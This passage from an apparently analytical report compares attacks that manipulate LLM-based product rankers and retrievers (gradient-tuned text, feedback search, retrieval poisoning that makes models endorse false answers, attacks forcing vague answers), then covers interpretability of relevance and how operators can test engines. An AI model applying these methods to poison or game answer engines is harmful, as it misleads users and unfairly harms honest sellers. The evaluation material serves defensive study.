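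The gap is large, but the attacks differed in writing quality as well as access. The surrogate produced short strings of near-nonsense, while the query-based texts were fluent and written by the closed model under attack. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the advantage came from feedback and how much from better writing.

The 33% to 37% result is still the strongest evidence in these studies that text tuned on an open language model can influence a closed one. But the setting was favorable. Each product had one list of ten, with the promoted product always at the bottom, so the text mainly had to overcome the model's tendency to follow the list's order. Kumar and Lakkaraju's shuffled trials show that success on a fixed list can be fragile. On a live engine, the candidate pages also change between runs of the same question.

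### Fifteen methods under the same conditions

*GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of attacks with and without access to model weights. Its benchmark measures how far a product or document moves in a ranking. An unrelated GEO-bench from Aggarwal and colleagues, the 2023 set of 10,000 queries behind the "40%" claim, measures how much of an answer draws on a page. Because the two share a name, a claim about "GEO-bench results" could refer to either.

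The researchers tested 15 methods on 729 products and documents in lists of seven to ten. They used the same ranking prompt each time, shuffled every list into ten orders and took the median rank. Their main measure is

rank gain = (rank before − rank after) ÷ (number of items in the list − 1)

If ErgoChair rises from eighth to fifth in a list of ten, its gain is 3 ÷ 9, or 0.33. A rise from last to first is a gain of 1.

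The three gradient methods used the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, which also ranked the products, so their texts did not have to transfer to another model. But Nimase and colleagues tuned the texts with each method's own prompt instead of the test prompt, because they reasoned that an attacker with the weights would still not know the operator's instructions.

They also tested the search method of Pfrommer and colleagues, in which a language model writes text, receives the product's resulting rank and revises the text. In a simpler version, the same model wrote one text without feedback. The remaining ten methods were general rewriting styles, mostly from the 2023 experiment. The table shows results for seven of the 15 methods. The last two columns come from a test in which another language model judged whether each text was written to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer.

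| Method | Information used | Rank gain | Moved to first place | Flagged by the judge | Gain left after removing flagged texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's method | Weights | 0.013 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Rank Anything First | Weights | 0.026 | 6% | 55% | 0 |
| StealthRank | Weights | 0.031 | 10% | 100% | 0 |
| One text, no feedback | None | 0.053 | 7% | 15% | 0.046 |
| Search with feedback | Rankings | 0.179 | 24% | 60% | 0.074 |
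| Rewriting in an authoritative tone | None | 0.083 | 9% | 10% | 0.078 |
| Rewriting in all styles combined | None | 0.125 | 22% | 31% | 0.108 |

In a list of ten, search with feedback moved a product up by about 1.6 places, while the gradient methods moved it by at most 0.3. The figure for Kumar and Lakkaraju's method covers 30 products, because its published code produced usable text for only one of the five datasets.

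Feedback seems to explain the search's success. The same small model wrote the texts with and without feedback, and adding feedback on the rankings more than tripled the gain, from 0.053 to 0.179. The search used less GPU time than the gradient methods (about 300 hours, compared with about 400 for Rank Anything First and 430 for StealthRank), so more computing doesn't explain its lead over them.

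The rewriting results look better than those of Puerto and colleagues, who found average gains close to zero. This may be partly because the rewriting model added sales language. Of the texts rewritten in all styles, 74% contained a promotional word or phrase such as "best" or "top choice", compared with 6% of the originals. Four of the ten styles had almost no effect.

The results also depend on the choice of products. Rank Anything First had a gain of 0.18 on the largest dataset, which contains 399 of the 729 items, but it lowered ranks on two of the others. The table gives each dataset equal weight. Weighting every item equally instead raises the method's gain from 0.026 to 0.097, which is above that of the single text without feedback but still well below that of the search.

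### Why the same attack can look strong or weak

The prompt may explain why the gradient methods did so badly. Xing and colleagues report an average rank of 3.69 for Llama-3.1-8B, which is a rank gain of about 0.20 if the average without added text is 5.5. Nimase and colleagues measured a gain of 0.02 with the same method, model and product collection.

They also produced texts with StealthRank's published code and changed only how they scored them. The average gain was 0.25 under StealthRank's own evaluation program and 0.05 under the shared conditions. On the collection that includes the coffee machines, the gain fell from 0.43 to 0.03, or from almost four places to less than one third of a place.

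The two evaluations worded the query, listed the products and marked the parts of the prompt differently, and only the shared one took the median over ten orderings. Nimase and colleagues did not test these differences separately, so the prompt is a likely but unproven cause. Anyone reading a success rate for a gradient attack should check whether the researchers tuned and tested the text with the same prompt.

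These results are more credible because Xiyang Hu, an author of the benchmark, is also an author of StealthRank and Rank Anything First, which both did badly on it.

In the benchmark, the search used rankings produced under the test prompt, while the gradient methods used the model's weights without that prompt. The result therefore shows that weights without the prompt helped less than rankings obtained with it, not that weights are useless. Nimase and colleagues say that gradient methods might close the gap if they used the real prompt or many different prompts, but they did not test this.

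That test still favors gradient methods compared with a real attack by an outsider. Someone attacking ChatGPT search has neither its weights nor its full instructions, and needs text tuned on one model to work on another. When Nimase and colleagues tried the Llama-tuned texts on GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, the gains from gradient methods ranged from −0.002 to 0.034. Text from the search on Llama gained 0.096, about half its original effect, and combined rewriting gained 0.082.

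An open model can help an attacker who never uses its gradients. In this benchmark, text produced by repeated trials on an open model influenced a closed model more than gradient-tuned text did. The trials needed 74 rankings per product on average. An open model can rank each revised listing immediately and in private, whereas on a live engine the attacker would have to publish each revision and wait for the engine to read the page again.

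Gradient texts were also easier to detect. Listings containing them had 1.6 to 9 times the perplexity of the originals, while the search and the more effective rewriting styles made listings more predictable. A filter for unnatural text would therefore mainly catch the weakest attacks.

The judge was set to flag 6% of the original listings, and it flagged 60% of the texts from the search. When a different language model wrote the texts, the judge flagged only 22%, and the search kept a gain of 0.136. None of the methods tried to deceive the judge, so it may flag fewer texts from methods that do.

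### Retrievers may be easier to copy

A retriever that compares meanings uses an embedding model to turn texts into lists of numbers. An open embedding model may be a closer substitute for a closed one than Llama is for the model behind ChatGPT, because embedding models are trained for much the same purpose and often have no hidden instructions from the operator.

In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) tested this with 3,452 factual questions and a collection of 361,000 passages. For each question, Qian added one document containing a false answer, tuned with the gradients of an open retriever called Contriever. The added document reached the top ten results for 84.6% of the questions. Llama-2, which wrote the responses, endorsed the false answer in 57.5% of cases.

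As a control, Qian added the false claim to relevant text without the gradient tuning. The document reached the top ten for 38.2% of the questions, and Llama-2 endorsed the claim in 14.7%. Gradient tuning therefore more than doubled the retrieval rate, the clearest benefit from weights in any of these studies.

Qian then tried the same documents with five other retrievers. The last two in the table use closed commercial embedding models.

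| Retriever | Document in the top ten | False answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever, used for tuning | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| DPR | 72.8% | 44.1% |
| BGE-base | 67.3% | 40.6% |
| ColBERTv2 | 61.4% | 37.2% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 64.7% | 39.8% |
| Cohere embed-v3 | 57.2% | 34.6% |

The average over the five was 64.7%, but part of that may not be transfer. The documents started from relevant text, so some would have ranked well without tuning, and the transfer results have no control like the one for Contriever. If untuned documents also reached the top ten for 38.2% of questions with Cohere's model, tuning would account for only 19 of the 57 percentage points. Transfer therefore appears much better than Rank Anything First achieved on GPT-5.1, but the difference may be smaller than the average suggests.

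The tests also used a fixed collection rather than a live search engine. As the collection grew from 100,000 to 21 million passages, the rate with Contriever fell from 86.4% to 74.2%, and the share of false answers endorsed fell from 59.8% to 41.5%. A web index is much larger, and a commercial engine can also consider links and a site's reputation.

Adding a reranker weakened the attack but did not stop it. With a small open reranker, the share of the attack's documents that reached the top ten fell from 84.6% to 73.2%, and the share of false answers endorsed fell from 57.5% to 46.8%. Two larger rerankers lowered the top-ten share to about 68%. When Qian also tuned the documents against the small reranker, the top-ten share rose back to 79.4%. Knowing the operator's reranker thus recovered about half of the drop in that share, though Qian did not test this against the larger rerankers.

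### An attack on retrieval that used only outputs

Access to a retriever's weights can help an attacker, but it isn't necessary. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies "soft failures", in which the system gives a fluent but noncommittal answer. A shopper who asked whether ErgoChair's seat suits tall people might get several sentences about conflicting opinions and no conclusion. The shopper could easily blame this on a lack of good sources.

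Zhang and colleagues tested open models, but their attack used only the system's final answers, with no access to weights, gradients or the retriever's internal numbers. It therefore does not show whether access to weights makes attacks stronger. A language model wrote a document for each question and revised it according to how informative the answers were.

The tests used 100 questions from each of three datasets, all of which the system normally answered well. With two sizes of Llama-2 and with Mistral-7B, between 80% and 98% of the answers became soft failures, depending on the model and dataset, while outright refusals stayed below 15%. With Llama-2-7B, the documents reached the top five results for at least 94% of the questions in every dataset, using either of two open retrievers.

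One of those retrievers was Contriever, and one of the datasets was the source of Qian's 3,452 questions. With that retriever and dataset, Zhang and colleagues' documents reached the top five in 97.8% of cases, while Qian's gradient-tuned documents reached the top ten in 84.6%. This shows that a very high retrieval rate is possible without gradients. The comparison can't show that querying works better than gradients against retrievers, because the question samples differed, Zhang and colleagues put the question itself in each document, and making an answer vague is a different goal from getting a model to endorse a particular falsehood.

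### Which comparisons are fair

The table shows the main results. "Direct effect" means the effect on the system that the researchers used to tune the text. The studies measured success differently, so figures in different rows are comparable only when they come from the same study and use the same measure.

| Study | Access | System used for tuning | Direct effect | Transferred effect | Setting |
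|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Lakkaraju | Weights | Llama-2 | Rarely listed product usually came first | Not tested | Ten fictitious coffee machines, fixed order |
| StealthRank, rescored by Nimase and colleagues | Weights | Llama-3.1-8B | Rank gain of 0.25 with its own scoring, 0.05 with shared scoring | 0.03 on GPT-4o-mini, shared scoring | Lists of up to ten, shuffled for shared scoring |
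| Rank Anything First, by Xing and colleagues | Weights | Llama-3.1-8B | Average rank of 3.37, with 5.5 expected without added text | 5.76 on GPT-5.1 | Ten cameras, shuffled |
| CORE, surrogate version, by Jin and colleagues | Surrogate's weights and examples of the target's rankings | Llama-3.1-8B | Not the aim | First in 33–37% of cases on four closed models | Ten products, promoted one last |
| CORE, query version, by Jin and colleagues | Target's rankings | Four closed models | First in 80% of cases | Not the aim | Ten products, promoted one last |
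| Gradient methods in Nimase and colleagues | Weights, but not the test prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Rank gain of 0.01–0.03 | 0.00–0.03 on GPT-4o-mini | Lists of up to ten, shuffled |
| Search with feedback in Nimase and colleagues | Rankings under the test prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Rank gain of 0.18 | 0.10 on GPT-4o-mini | Lists of up to ten, shuffled |
| SilentRetrieval, by Qian | Retriever's weights | Contriever | Top ten for 85% of questions | 65% on average, 57–65% on closed models | One document per question, 361,000 passages |
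| Soft failures, by Zhang and colleagues | Final answers | Open models and retrievers | 80–98% of answers made vague | Reported for closed models in limited tests | One document per question |

Among the table's sources, the benchmark by Nimase and colleagues has the cleanest comparison, between writing a single text and searching for a better one using feedback from queries. The same model wrote the texts in both cases, for the same products and the same ranking model, so the difference is good evidence that this feedback makes an attack stronger. Qian's test with and without gradient tuning is similarly good evidence that access to a retriever's weights strengthens attacks on that retriever.

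Comparing the gradient methods with the search is a fair way to judge the danger from an outsider who doesn't know the operator's prompt. But it doesn't fairly test whether gradients contain more useful information than rankings, because only the search had feedback under the real prompt. The two versions of CORE can be fairly compared as complete methods, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access, because one version produced nonsense and the other produced persuasive prose.

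A decisive experiment would give two attackers the same model, prompt and products, require equally natural text from both, and give only one of them the weights. None of these studies ran this experiment on a language model. An answer engine's operator could run it on the real system because it has both the weights and the prompt. Gradient attacks did poorly when the attacker lacked the prompt, but since the operator has it, those results are no reason to leave gradient attacks out of its own tests.

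## Reading a model's internals to learn what it prefers

A gradient shows which small changes to a page would raise its rank in one particular model, but it doesn't explain why the model ranks pages as it does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such explanations by tracing a model's behavior to its internal components and calculations. Some search marketers say they can use this research to learn how to get a brand recommended. So far, researchers have learned a fair amount about where open models process relevance, but little about which qualities of a page lead a model to rate it as relevant.

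### Activation patching on one relevance judgment

Suppose we ask an open model whether a passage answers the query "office chair for tall people". It outputs "yes" for a passage that gives the height of ErgoChair's seat and "no" for one about removing coffee stains. Activation patching is a method for finding which of the model's components cause that difference.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and a feed-forward network, which processes the information at each word separately. To test one of these components, a researcher runs the model three times:

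1. Run the model on the relevant passage and save the component's activations.
2. Run it on the irrelevant passage and record the answer.
3. Run it on the irrelevant passage again, but swap in the saved activations for that one component.

If the answer moves from no toward yes in the third run, the component carries some of the information that separates the two passages. To measure how far the answer moves, researchers use logits, the scores a model gives to possible next words before it chooses one. They subtract the logit for "no" from the logit for "yes" to get a gap for each run, and then calculate

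effect = (gap after swapping − gap for irrelevant passage) ÷ (gap for relevant passage − gap for irrelevant passage)

If the gap is 4 for the seat-height passage and −2 for the stain passage, and swapping one component's activations raises the stain passage's gap to 1, the effect is (1 + 2) ÷ (4 + 2) = 0.5. The swap restored half the difference. An effect of 0 means the swap changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original answer. The effects of separate components don't have to add up to 1, because one component often passes on what another has computed.

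Patching gives evidence of cause and not just correlation, because the researcher intervenes in the model's calculation. But it explains only the difference between the two texts being compared.

### Where a model works out relevance

*How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* (Liu, Mao and Wen, 2025) applied this method to Llama-3.1-8B, the same open model that several of the ranking attacks targeted. The study used 100 queries from MS MARCO, a standard collection of search queries and passages. Each query came with a passage that people had marked as relevant and an irrelevant one from a keyword search. In some runs the model judged the relevance of a single passage, and in others it judged whether the first of two passages was more relevant.

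The early layers mostly processed the passages and the query, and the middle layers combined them with the instruction. From about the middle of the model onward, the effects moved to the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. When the model judged one passage, attention in layer 15 had an effect of 0.35 at that position.

In the two-passage runs, the first layer's feed-forward network had an effect of 0.64 at the passage positions. This is less informative than it looks, because replacing what the first layer has computed about a passage is close to replacing the passage itself, which we would expect to have a large effect.

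Most of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads had almost no effect on the answer. Two stood out at the last position, and one of them, in the final layer, directly pushed the output toward "yes" or "no". Some other heads seemed to compare the query's words with the passage's, but even the strongest had an effect of only about 0.1. Liu and colleagues suggest that judging relevance also depends on the model's general knowledge, which many components have to supply together. They found similar patterns with a second set of questions and in two other open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

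They then disabled groups of heads by replacing their activations with average values. The table shows the results when the model judged one passage at a time. F1 measures accuracy, and random guessing would score about 0.5 here. Ranking quality runs from 0 to 1.

| Heads disabled | Relevance judgments (F1) | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 80 chosen at random | 0.91 | 0.60 |
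| 20 with most effect at the passage | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 20 with most effect at the query | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 20 with most effect at the instruction | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 20 with most effect at the last position | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| All four groups of 20 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Without the 80 selected heads, about 8% of the total, the model could only guess, and its ranking scored 0.51, the same as the keyword search order it was given. Disabling 80 random heads had almost no effect, so the selected ones are clearly necessary. Liu and colleagues don't claim that these heads are sufficient for judging relevance. Most of the damage came from heads at the last position, some of which control the word "yes", so the model may have lost the ability to report a judgment as well as the ability to form one.

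ErgoChair's GEO firm could not use these results to write a better product page. The two passages for each query differed in many ways, including subject and vocabulary, so the experiment can't show whether a measurement, a statistic or a repeated keyword determined the judgment.

To find that out, researchers have to change one feature of a text at a time. Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff did this for retrievers in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (2024). According to *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2025), Chen's team isolated components that follow rules about word frequency, such as the rule that a document should score higher if it uses a query word more often, other things being equal.

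*MechIR* (2025) provides software for similar tests on open retrievers and rerankers. A researcher might add a query word to the end of a document and compare the result with a version that has meaningless padding in the same place, so that length can't explain the difference. Patching then shows which components respond to the extra word. This is closer to what a site owner would want to know, since it could show how a retriever processes keyword stuffing. But the owner could learn whether stuffing works on that retriever by comparing the two scores, without examining its internals.

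### How the operator's wording changes the ranking

Operators often begin a reranker's prompt by giving the model a role, such as expert search assistant. Wang and colleagues tested 300 flattering and 300 unflattering descriptions of the assistant on Llama-3.1-8B. The descriptions differed in only three words.

On one standard set of queries, ranking quality under the unflattering descriptions ranged from 0.094 to 0.555. The flattering descriptions gave more consistent results. Some of the unflattering ones described an assistant that ranks "wrongly" or "incorrectly", so the model may have scored badly by doing what the prompt implied. It is harder to explain why some unflattering descriptions did better than no description when the model compared passages in pairs.

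Wang and colleagues then patched activations from runs with a flattering role into runs with an unflattering one. Information about the role started at the role's words in the early layers, mixed with the instruction in the middle layers and then reached the last position. Patching the query or passage positions had almost no effect. The adverb ("accurately" or "wrongly") mattered most, the adjective less, and the choice between "can", "will" and "shall" hardly at all. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same general flow, though the role and the instruction interacted earlier in Mistral and later in Qwen.

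The strongest single head had a patching effect of only 0.124. But disabling one head sometimes changed the model's performance a lot, particularly under unflattering roles. A small patching effect therefore doesn't prove that a component is unimportant.

This study and the one by Liu and colleagues both examined Llama-3.1-8B with MS MARCO queries. Liu and colleagues found the most influential heads at the last position in layers 15 and 31, while Wang and colleagues found them in layers 13 and 14. The results probably differ because one study compared relevant passages with irrelevant ones and the other compared good roles with bad ones. Anyone who claims to have found a model's "relevance circuit" or "brand circuit" should therefore say which two texts they compared.

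Site owners can't choose the role and usually can't see it. If three words can change a ranking this much, a firm that studies Llama under its own prompt may learn about a ranker that behaves quite differently from the operator's. This may also be why the attacks that worked under their own prompts failed under a shared one.

### Where brand preferences come from

The most detailed evidence on brand preference comes from comparing models' answers, not from finding circuits. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about brands in 42 categories. When asked to name a running shoe brand, models said Nike, but when asked to recommend one, they said Brooks. The named and recommended brands differed in 26 of the 42 categories. The named brands were market leaders, while the recommended ones were mostly niche or specialist.

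Parikh traced the difference through three open training pipelines. The models came to associate the recommended brand with advice during pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text. Training on example answers had little effect on their choices. The large change came from preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers. It shifted the models' choices by 11 to 24 points in all three pipelines.

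The preference data contained almost no brands, and the models' choices changed for more than brands. They also switched from ketchup to pesto when asked to choose a sauce. Parikh suspects that the models acquired this preference from the judge models that decided which training answers were better, but says that nobody knows exactly how it arises. If Parikh is right, ErgoChair's success depends partly on whether it fits a general preference that the developer instilled by accident, and editing the product page wouldn't change that preference in the current model.

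Such a preference may matter less when the model has real differences to consider. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) measured brand bias by asking models about products. The models chose well-known brands almost every time when the products were otherwise identical, but this dominance disappeared when the products differed in quality. Product attributes then explained 82% of the variation in the models' recommendations. On this evidence, ErgoChair's main disadvantage against a famous rival is a page with no information that distinguishes the two chairs.

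That is more encouraging for new brands than the 2024 experiment by Pfrommer and colleagues, in which a product's name mattered far more to GPT-4 Turbo than the text of its page. The two studies used different models and different product information, and real product pages are messier than a short list of attributes. Researchers could settle the disagreement by swapping brand names and attributes on full pages, again without access to model weights.

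### What search marketers claim

Anyone can examine the internals of an open model with public tools. The best known is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released for Gemma 3, one of Google's open models. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, the toolkit includes sparse autoencoders for every layer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model that breaks activations down into features, each of which responds to a particular concept, such as words about cats. The toolkit also includes transcoders, which help researchers follow multi-step calculations.

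Google DeepMind presents these tools as a way to study problems such as hallucinations and jailbreaks. A GEO firm could use them to look for a feature that responds to office chairs or luxury brands. But a feature can respond to a brand without influencing whether the model recommends it, so the firm would have to change the feature's value and check whether the recommendation changed.

Dejan AI, an Australian agency that sells optimization for AI search, promotes this kind of analysis to marketers. Its *Neural Circuit Analysis Framework for Brand Mention Optimization* proposes studying Gemma to find components that are active when the model is about to mention a brand. In the case study, prompts designed around these "circuits" led to brand mentions 78% of the time, compared with 42% for ordinary prompts.

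The agency introduces the case study as hypothetical, so these figures are not evidence. But it describes 500 test prompts and a validation test as if someone had run them, so a reader who sees only the percentages could mistake them for results. Even real figures would be of limited use to a seller, because the prompts are questions a user would type, not text for a web page. The example prompt also asks for a premium product, and such a question would favor a premium brand whether or not it activated any special circuit.

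Dejan AI has since reported experiments on open models. In August 2026, it reported that disabling certain neurons made Gemma 4 identify itself as Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. This suggests that an agency can find components with a visible effect, but the effect was on how the model identified itself, not on its recommendations.

Dejan AI's *EmbeddingGemma* describes work to identify "brand circuits" across the Gemini and Gemma families. Outsiders can't observe Gemini's circuits because its weights are closed. The agency can compare the two families' outputs, but similar outputs don't prove that the models produce them in the same way.

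### What Gemma reveals about Gemini

Dejan AI's *Gemma 4 Brand Authority Map*, published in April 2026, compares the outputs of two models. The agency asked Gemma 4 to name 100 brands at random, repeated the request 14,044 times, and compared the results with 200,000 earlier runs of Gemini 3 Flash. It scored each brand by how often and how early the model named it.

The two models shared 39 of their top 50 brands, and both put Apple first, but other positions differed widely. Mercedes-Benz was 10th for Gemini and 34th for Gemma, while Nestlé was 36th for Gemini and 16th for Gemma. Google was 4th for Gemini and 17th for Gemma. The agency calls Google's drop the largest shift in the data and attributes it to "self-reference bias" in Google's proprietary model, but its own figures show that Mercedes-Benz fell further. Google also developed both models, so a bias toward its own name doesn't obviously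 explain why only one of them ranked it highly.

Some of the differences may come from the method. The agency asked Gemini for names in lowercase without spaces but let Gemma write them normally, and it used different rules to merge variant spellings. Gemma also repeated names within a list. Visa appeared 28,731 times in the 14,044 runs, or about twice per list. The agency says the stricter wording of Gemini's prompt reduced such repeats.

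A larger problem for marketers is that the test measured which brands a model recalls when it isn't searching or being asked for advice. Parikh found that in most categories, models name one brand and recommend another. Even if Gemma and Gemini recalled the same brands, ErgoChair couldn't assume they would recommend the same chair.

### What a similarity of 0.83 means

Dejan AI's most widely used result concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers that many retrievers compare. On 14 August 2026, the agency reported that it could predict Gemini's embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.83 by applying a linear formula to embeddings from a free, open Gemma model with 300 million weights.

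Some resemblance is unsurprising. Google has an open embedding model of this size, EmbeddingGemma, and Google's *Gemma explained* describes Gemini Embedding as its teacher. Dejan AI calls EmbeddingGemma a "window" into how Google's search infrastructure works. But a shared teacher doesn't show that Google's AI search uses either model to choose pages.

Cosine similarity treats two lists of numbers as arrows and measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when the arrows are at right angles. A similarity of 0.83 corresponds to an angle of about 34 degrees, so the predicted embedding points in roughly the right direction but is still considerably off.

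The error's effect on ranking depends on how it varies between texts. Suppose, in two dimensions for simplicity, that Gemini places a query at 0 degrees, ErgoChair's page at 20 and a rival's page at 30. ErgoChair is closer to the query and should rank first. If the free model shifts all three by 34 degrees in the same direction, every prediction has a similarity of 0.83, and the ranking is still correct. If it instead shifts ErgoChair's page 34 degrees the opposite way, the query is at 34 degrees, the rival at 64 and ErgoChair at −14. Every prediction still has a similarity of 0.83, but the rival is now 30 degrees from the query and ErgoChair 48, so the ranking is wrong.

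An earlier experiment by the same agency shows how widely the two measures can differ. Dejan AI's *Live Blog* describes an attempt to translate embeddings of 39 pages between Gemini and another open model.

| Direction of translation | Average cosine similarity | Correct page was the closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Open model to Gemini | 0.81 | 1 of 39 |
| Gemini to open model | 0.86 | 38 of 39 |

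Although its cosine similarity was 0.81, the translation picked out the correct page no more often than random guessing would. It did contain some information, since the correct page ranked 13th on average, compared with 20th for guessing. One possible explanation is that all 39 pages came from the agency's own website and had similar embeddings. A translation that turned every page into the same average embedding would then score well on cosine similarity but be useless for telling the pages apart.

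The newer model used a different method and may do much better. To show that the model can predict rankings, the agency would have to report how often the model and Gemini choose the same top pages for real queries. Qian's attack on retrievers also worked on two closed embedding models, which suggests that embedding models can be similar enough for an attack on one to work on another. But Qian measured where the documents ranked, not just how similar the embeddings were.

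Other marketers already base advice on the 0.83 figure. In *Content Embedding Alignment*, Bernstein (2026), who runs another optimization agency, recommends using the free model to compare pages with the ideal answer to a query and rewriting the parts that score lowest. Bernstein also says the model is not a ranking algorithm and a high score doesn't guarantee a citation. The article gives this caveat too little weight, because even a perfect copy of Gemini's embeddings could help only with retrieval.

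### Whether interpretability could strengthen an attack

Nobody appears to have published a study in which interpretability findings made a ranking attack on a deployed answer engine more effective. Gradient attacks such as the one in *StealthRank* (2025) search for text that works without first identifying which model components cause a ranking. When Xing and colleagues call Rank Anything First "interpretable", they mean that the method builds its text one piece at a time, not that they studied the model's circuits.

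Such an attack may be possible. *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (Winninger, Addad and Kapusta, 2025) reports that interpretability greatly reduced the computation needed to attack open models in a task other than search ranking. Related models may also share more than general brand preferences. Llama, Qwen and Mistral process relevance in similar stages, and Gemma and Gemini come from the same developer. If Gemma and Gemini shared a feature that made them favor a page, text that activated it in Gemma might also work on Gemini.

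However, models that process text in similar stages do not necessarily share a weakness. An attention head's number identifies it only within one model, and head 4 of layer 15 in Llama has no known counterpart in ChatGPT. Knowing that both models combine the query with the instruction in their middle layers would not help anyone choose a sentence for a product page. An attacker would need to find a specific feature, show that it affects rankings, and then show that the closed model has it too. The last step requires tests on the closed model's outputs.

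Preferences can also change between versions. Dejan AI reported in October 2026 that its score for tables, which every Gemini Flash model had favored, dropped from 93.6% to 31.5% in Gemini 4 Argon. Dejan AI is an interested party. Argon is also not a Flash model, so the drop may reflect the type of model as much as its age. But if a preference can differ this much within one family, findings about a related open model may not apply well to the engine people are using. Operators don't have this problem, and could build detectors that read their own model's activations.

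An attacker can also learn what a model prefers with little effort by querying it. To test whether it prefers pages with prices, for example, the attacker can show it two versions of a page and see which one it chooses. Dejan AI did something similar in July 2026, despite its interest in circuits. It found that Gemini chose the first of two pages 92% of the time. Ordinary pages never won when placed second, but pages rewritten to match 31 preferences the agency had measured won from that position 15% of the time. Interpretability would be worth the effort only if it revealed something that such comparisons miss, or found the same preferences with far fewer queries.

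## Testing an answer engine for susceptibility to manipulation

Suppose the operator of an answer engine wants to know whether a false claim on ErgoChair's page could get its chair recommended. An evaluator could add the claim to a copy of the page, ask the engine for the best office chair and read the answer. A useful test also has to rule out two other explanations for the result. The engine might have recommended the chair even without the claim, or it might have left the chair out because it never read the page.

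### Choosing the stage and the attacker

The evaluator first chooses whether to place the altered page directly in the model's context or return it to the index, where it has to compete with other pages.

Yin and colleagues tested seven attacks in their product search system. When the product had originally ranked tenth, the retriever failed to return about a fifth of the altered listings. In a test that guaranteed every listing a place among the ten candidates, adding a reranker raised the attacks' average success rate by 16.5 percentage points because it moved altered listings up. Passing only the top five to the model then lowered that rate by 4.6 points. A test that skips these stages can therefore overstate or understate the danger.

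Testing only the whole engine, on the other hand, doesn't show which stage stopped an attack. In the full system, the three gradient-based attacks succeeded in 2% of cases or fewer. They succeeded in at most 2.5% of cases even when their listings were guaranteed a place among the ten, because the reranker seldom moved those listings into the top five. Yin and colleagues needed both tests to show that the retriever alone didn't explain the failures.

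Next, the evaluator decides what the attacker knows and how many attempts they get. The evaluator should report the number of attempts, because the success rate in experiments by Caville and colleagues rose from 10% after one attempt to 50% after twenty. They should also report whether the attacker practiced on the engine itself or on a different model, since text developed on one model often loses much of its effect on another.

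### Separating the attack from everything else

The baseline is how often the engine recommends a product, such as a chair, when nobody has altered the product's page. Without it, the evaluator would credit the attack with recommendations that the product would have received anyway. The evaluator should alternate baseline runs with runs that use the altered page, because the index or the model can change during a test.

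Martinez recommends adding a placebo, a harmless edit of similar length, because any added text changes the page's length and how well it matches the query, and either change could affect the result. If the attack is an invented laboratory rating, the placebo could be a true sentence about how ErgoChair packs its chairs. If the engine recommends the chair in 20% of runs with the original page, 28% with the packing sentence and 45% with the false rating, the rating's own effect is 17 percentage points. Without the placebo, the effect would appear to be 25 points.

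The evaluator should also shuffle the sources, using the same set of orders for the original page, the placebo and the attack. If the altered page always appears in the same place, the evaluator can't separate the effect of its text from the effect of its position. Yin and colleagues moved altered listings between sixth and tenth place in otherwise identical lists. The reranker was more likely to favor a listing in tenth place, while the model that wrote the answer was more likely to recommend it from sixth.

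Because answers vary between runs, the evaluator has to repeat each question. Martinez suggests starting with three to five phrasings of each question and seven or eight runs, then adding more until the result is precise enough for the decision. As in measuring visibility, adding new questions usually helps more than rerunning old ones. Caville and colleagues ran 124 trials on only eight combinations of question and model, and the success rates for those combinations ranged from 26% to 100%.

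Finally, the evaluator should report the attack's success rate across all runs, including those in which the engine didn't search, cited nothing or returned an error. As with citation rates, leaving these runs out overstates how often users encounter manipulated answers. The evaluator should also report the rate for only the runs with a search, which better measures how well the engine resists the attack, since an engine that doesn't search isn't exposed to it.

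*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) narrows the count further by including in its "fooled rate" only runs in which the agent saw a page or search result naming the invented brand. This rate measures the agent's judgment well but doesn't show how often agents would come across such pages.

A test should count refusals separately. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026), a study of attacks on search agents, treats a refusal to answer as one form of successful attack because the user gets no service, while other researchers count it as a successful defense. If false pages make an engine refuse to recommend any chair, ErgoChair gains nothing, but its honest rivals lose a recommendation and the shopper gets no help.

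### Old spam and new attacks on whole engines

In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whole engines against spam that already worked on Google. They surveyed ten engines and tested nine: ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Komo and five open-source systems. They left out Google's AI Overviews because the summaries did not appear consistently.

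They ran 11,800 Google searches and used classifiers to pick out spam pages among the top 50 results. They kept 1,000 pages, each paired with the query that had found it, including 200 for each of five established spam techniques. The techniques included link farms, which are networks of poor sites that link to one another, and cloaking, which shows a search engine's crawler a different page from the one users see. They then sent each query to each engine three times, making 27,000 requests in total. They counted an attack as successful if the spam page appeared among the answer's final references.

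| Stage | Attacks stopped, of those that reached the stage | Attacks stopped so far |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Retrieval | 98.2% | 98.48% |
| Writing the answer | 85.2% | 99.78% |

Only about 2 in 1,000 attacks succeeded. Multiplying each engine's published rates gives about 16 in 1,000 for Komo, 6 in 1,000 for Perplexity and none for ChatGPT.

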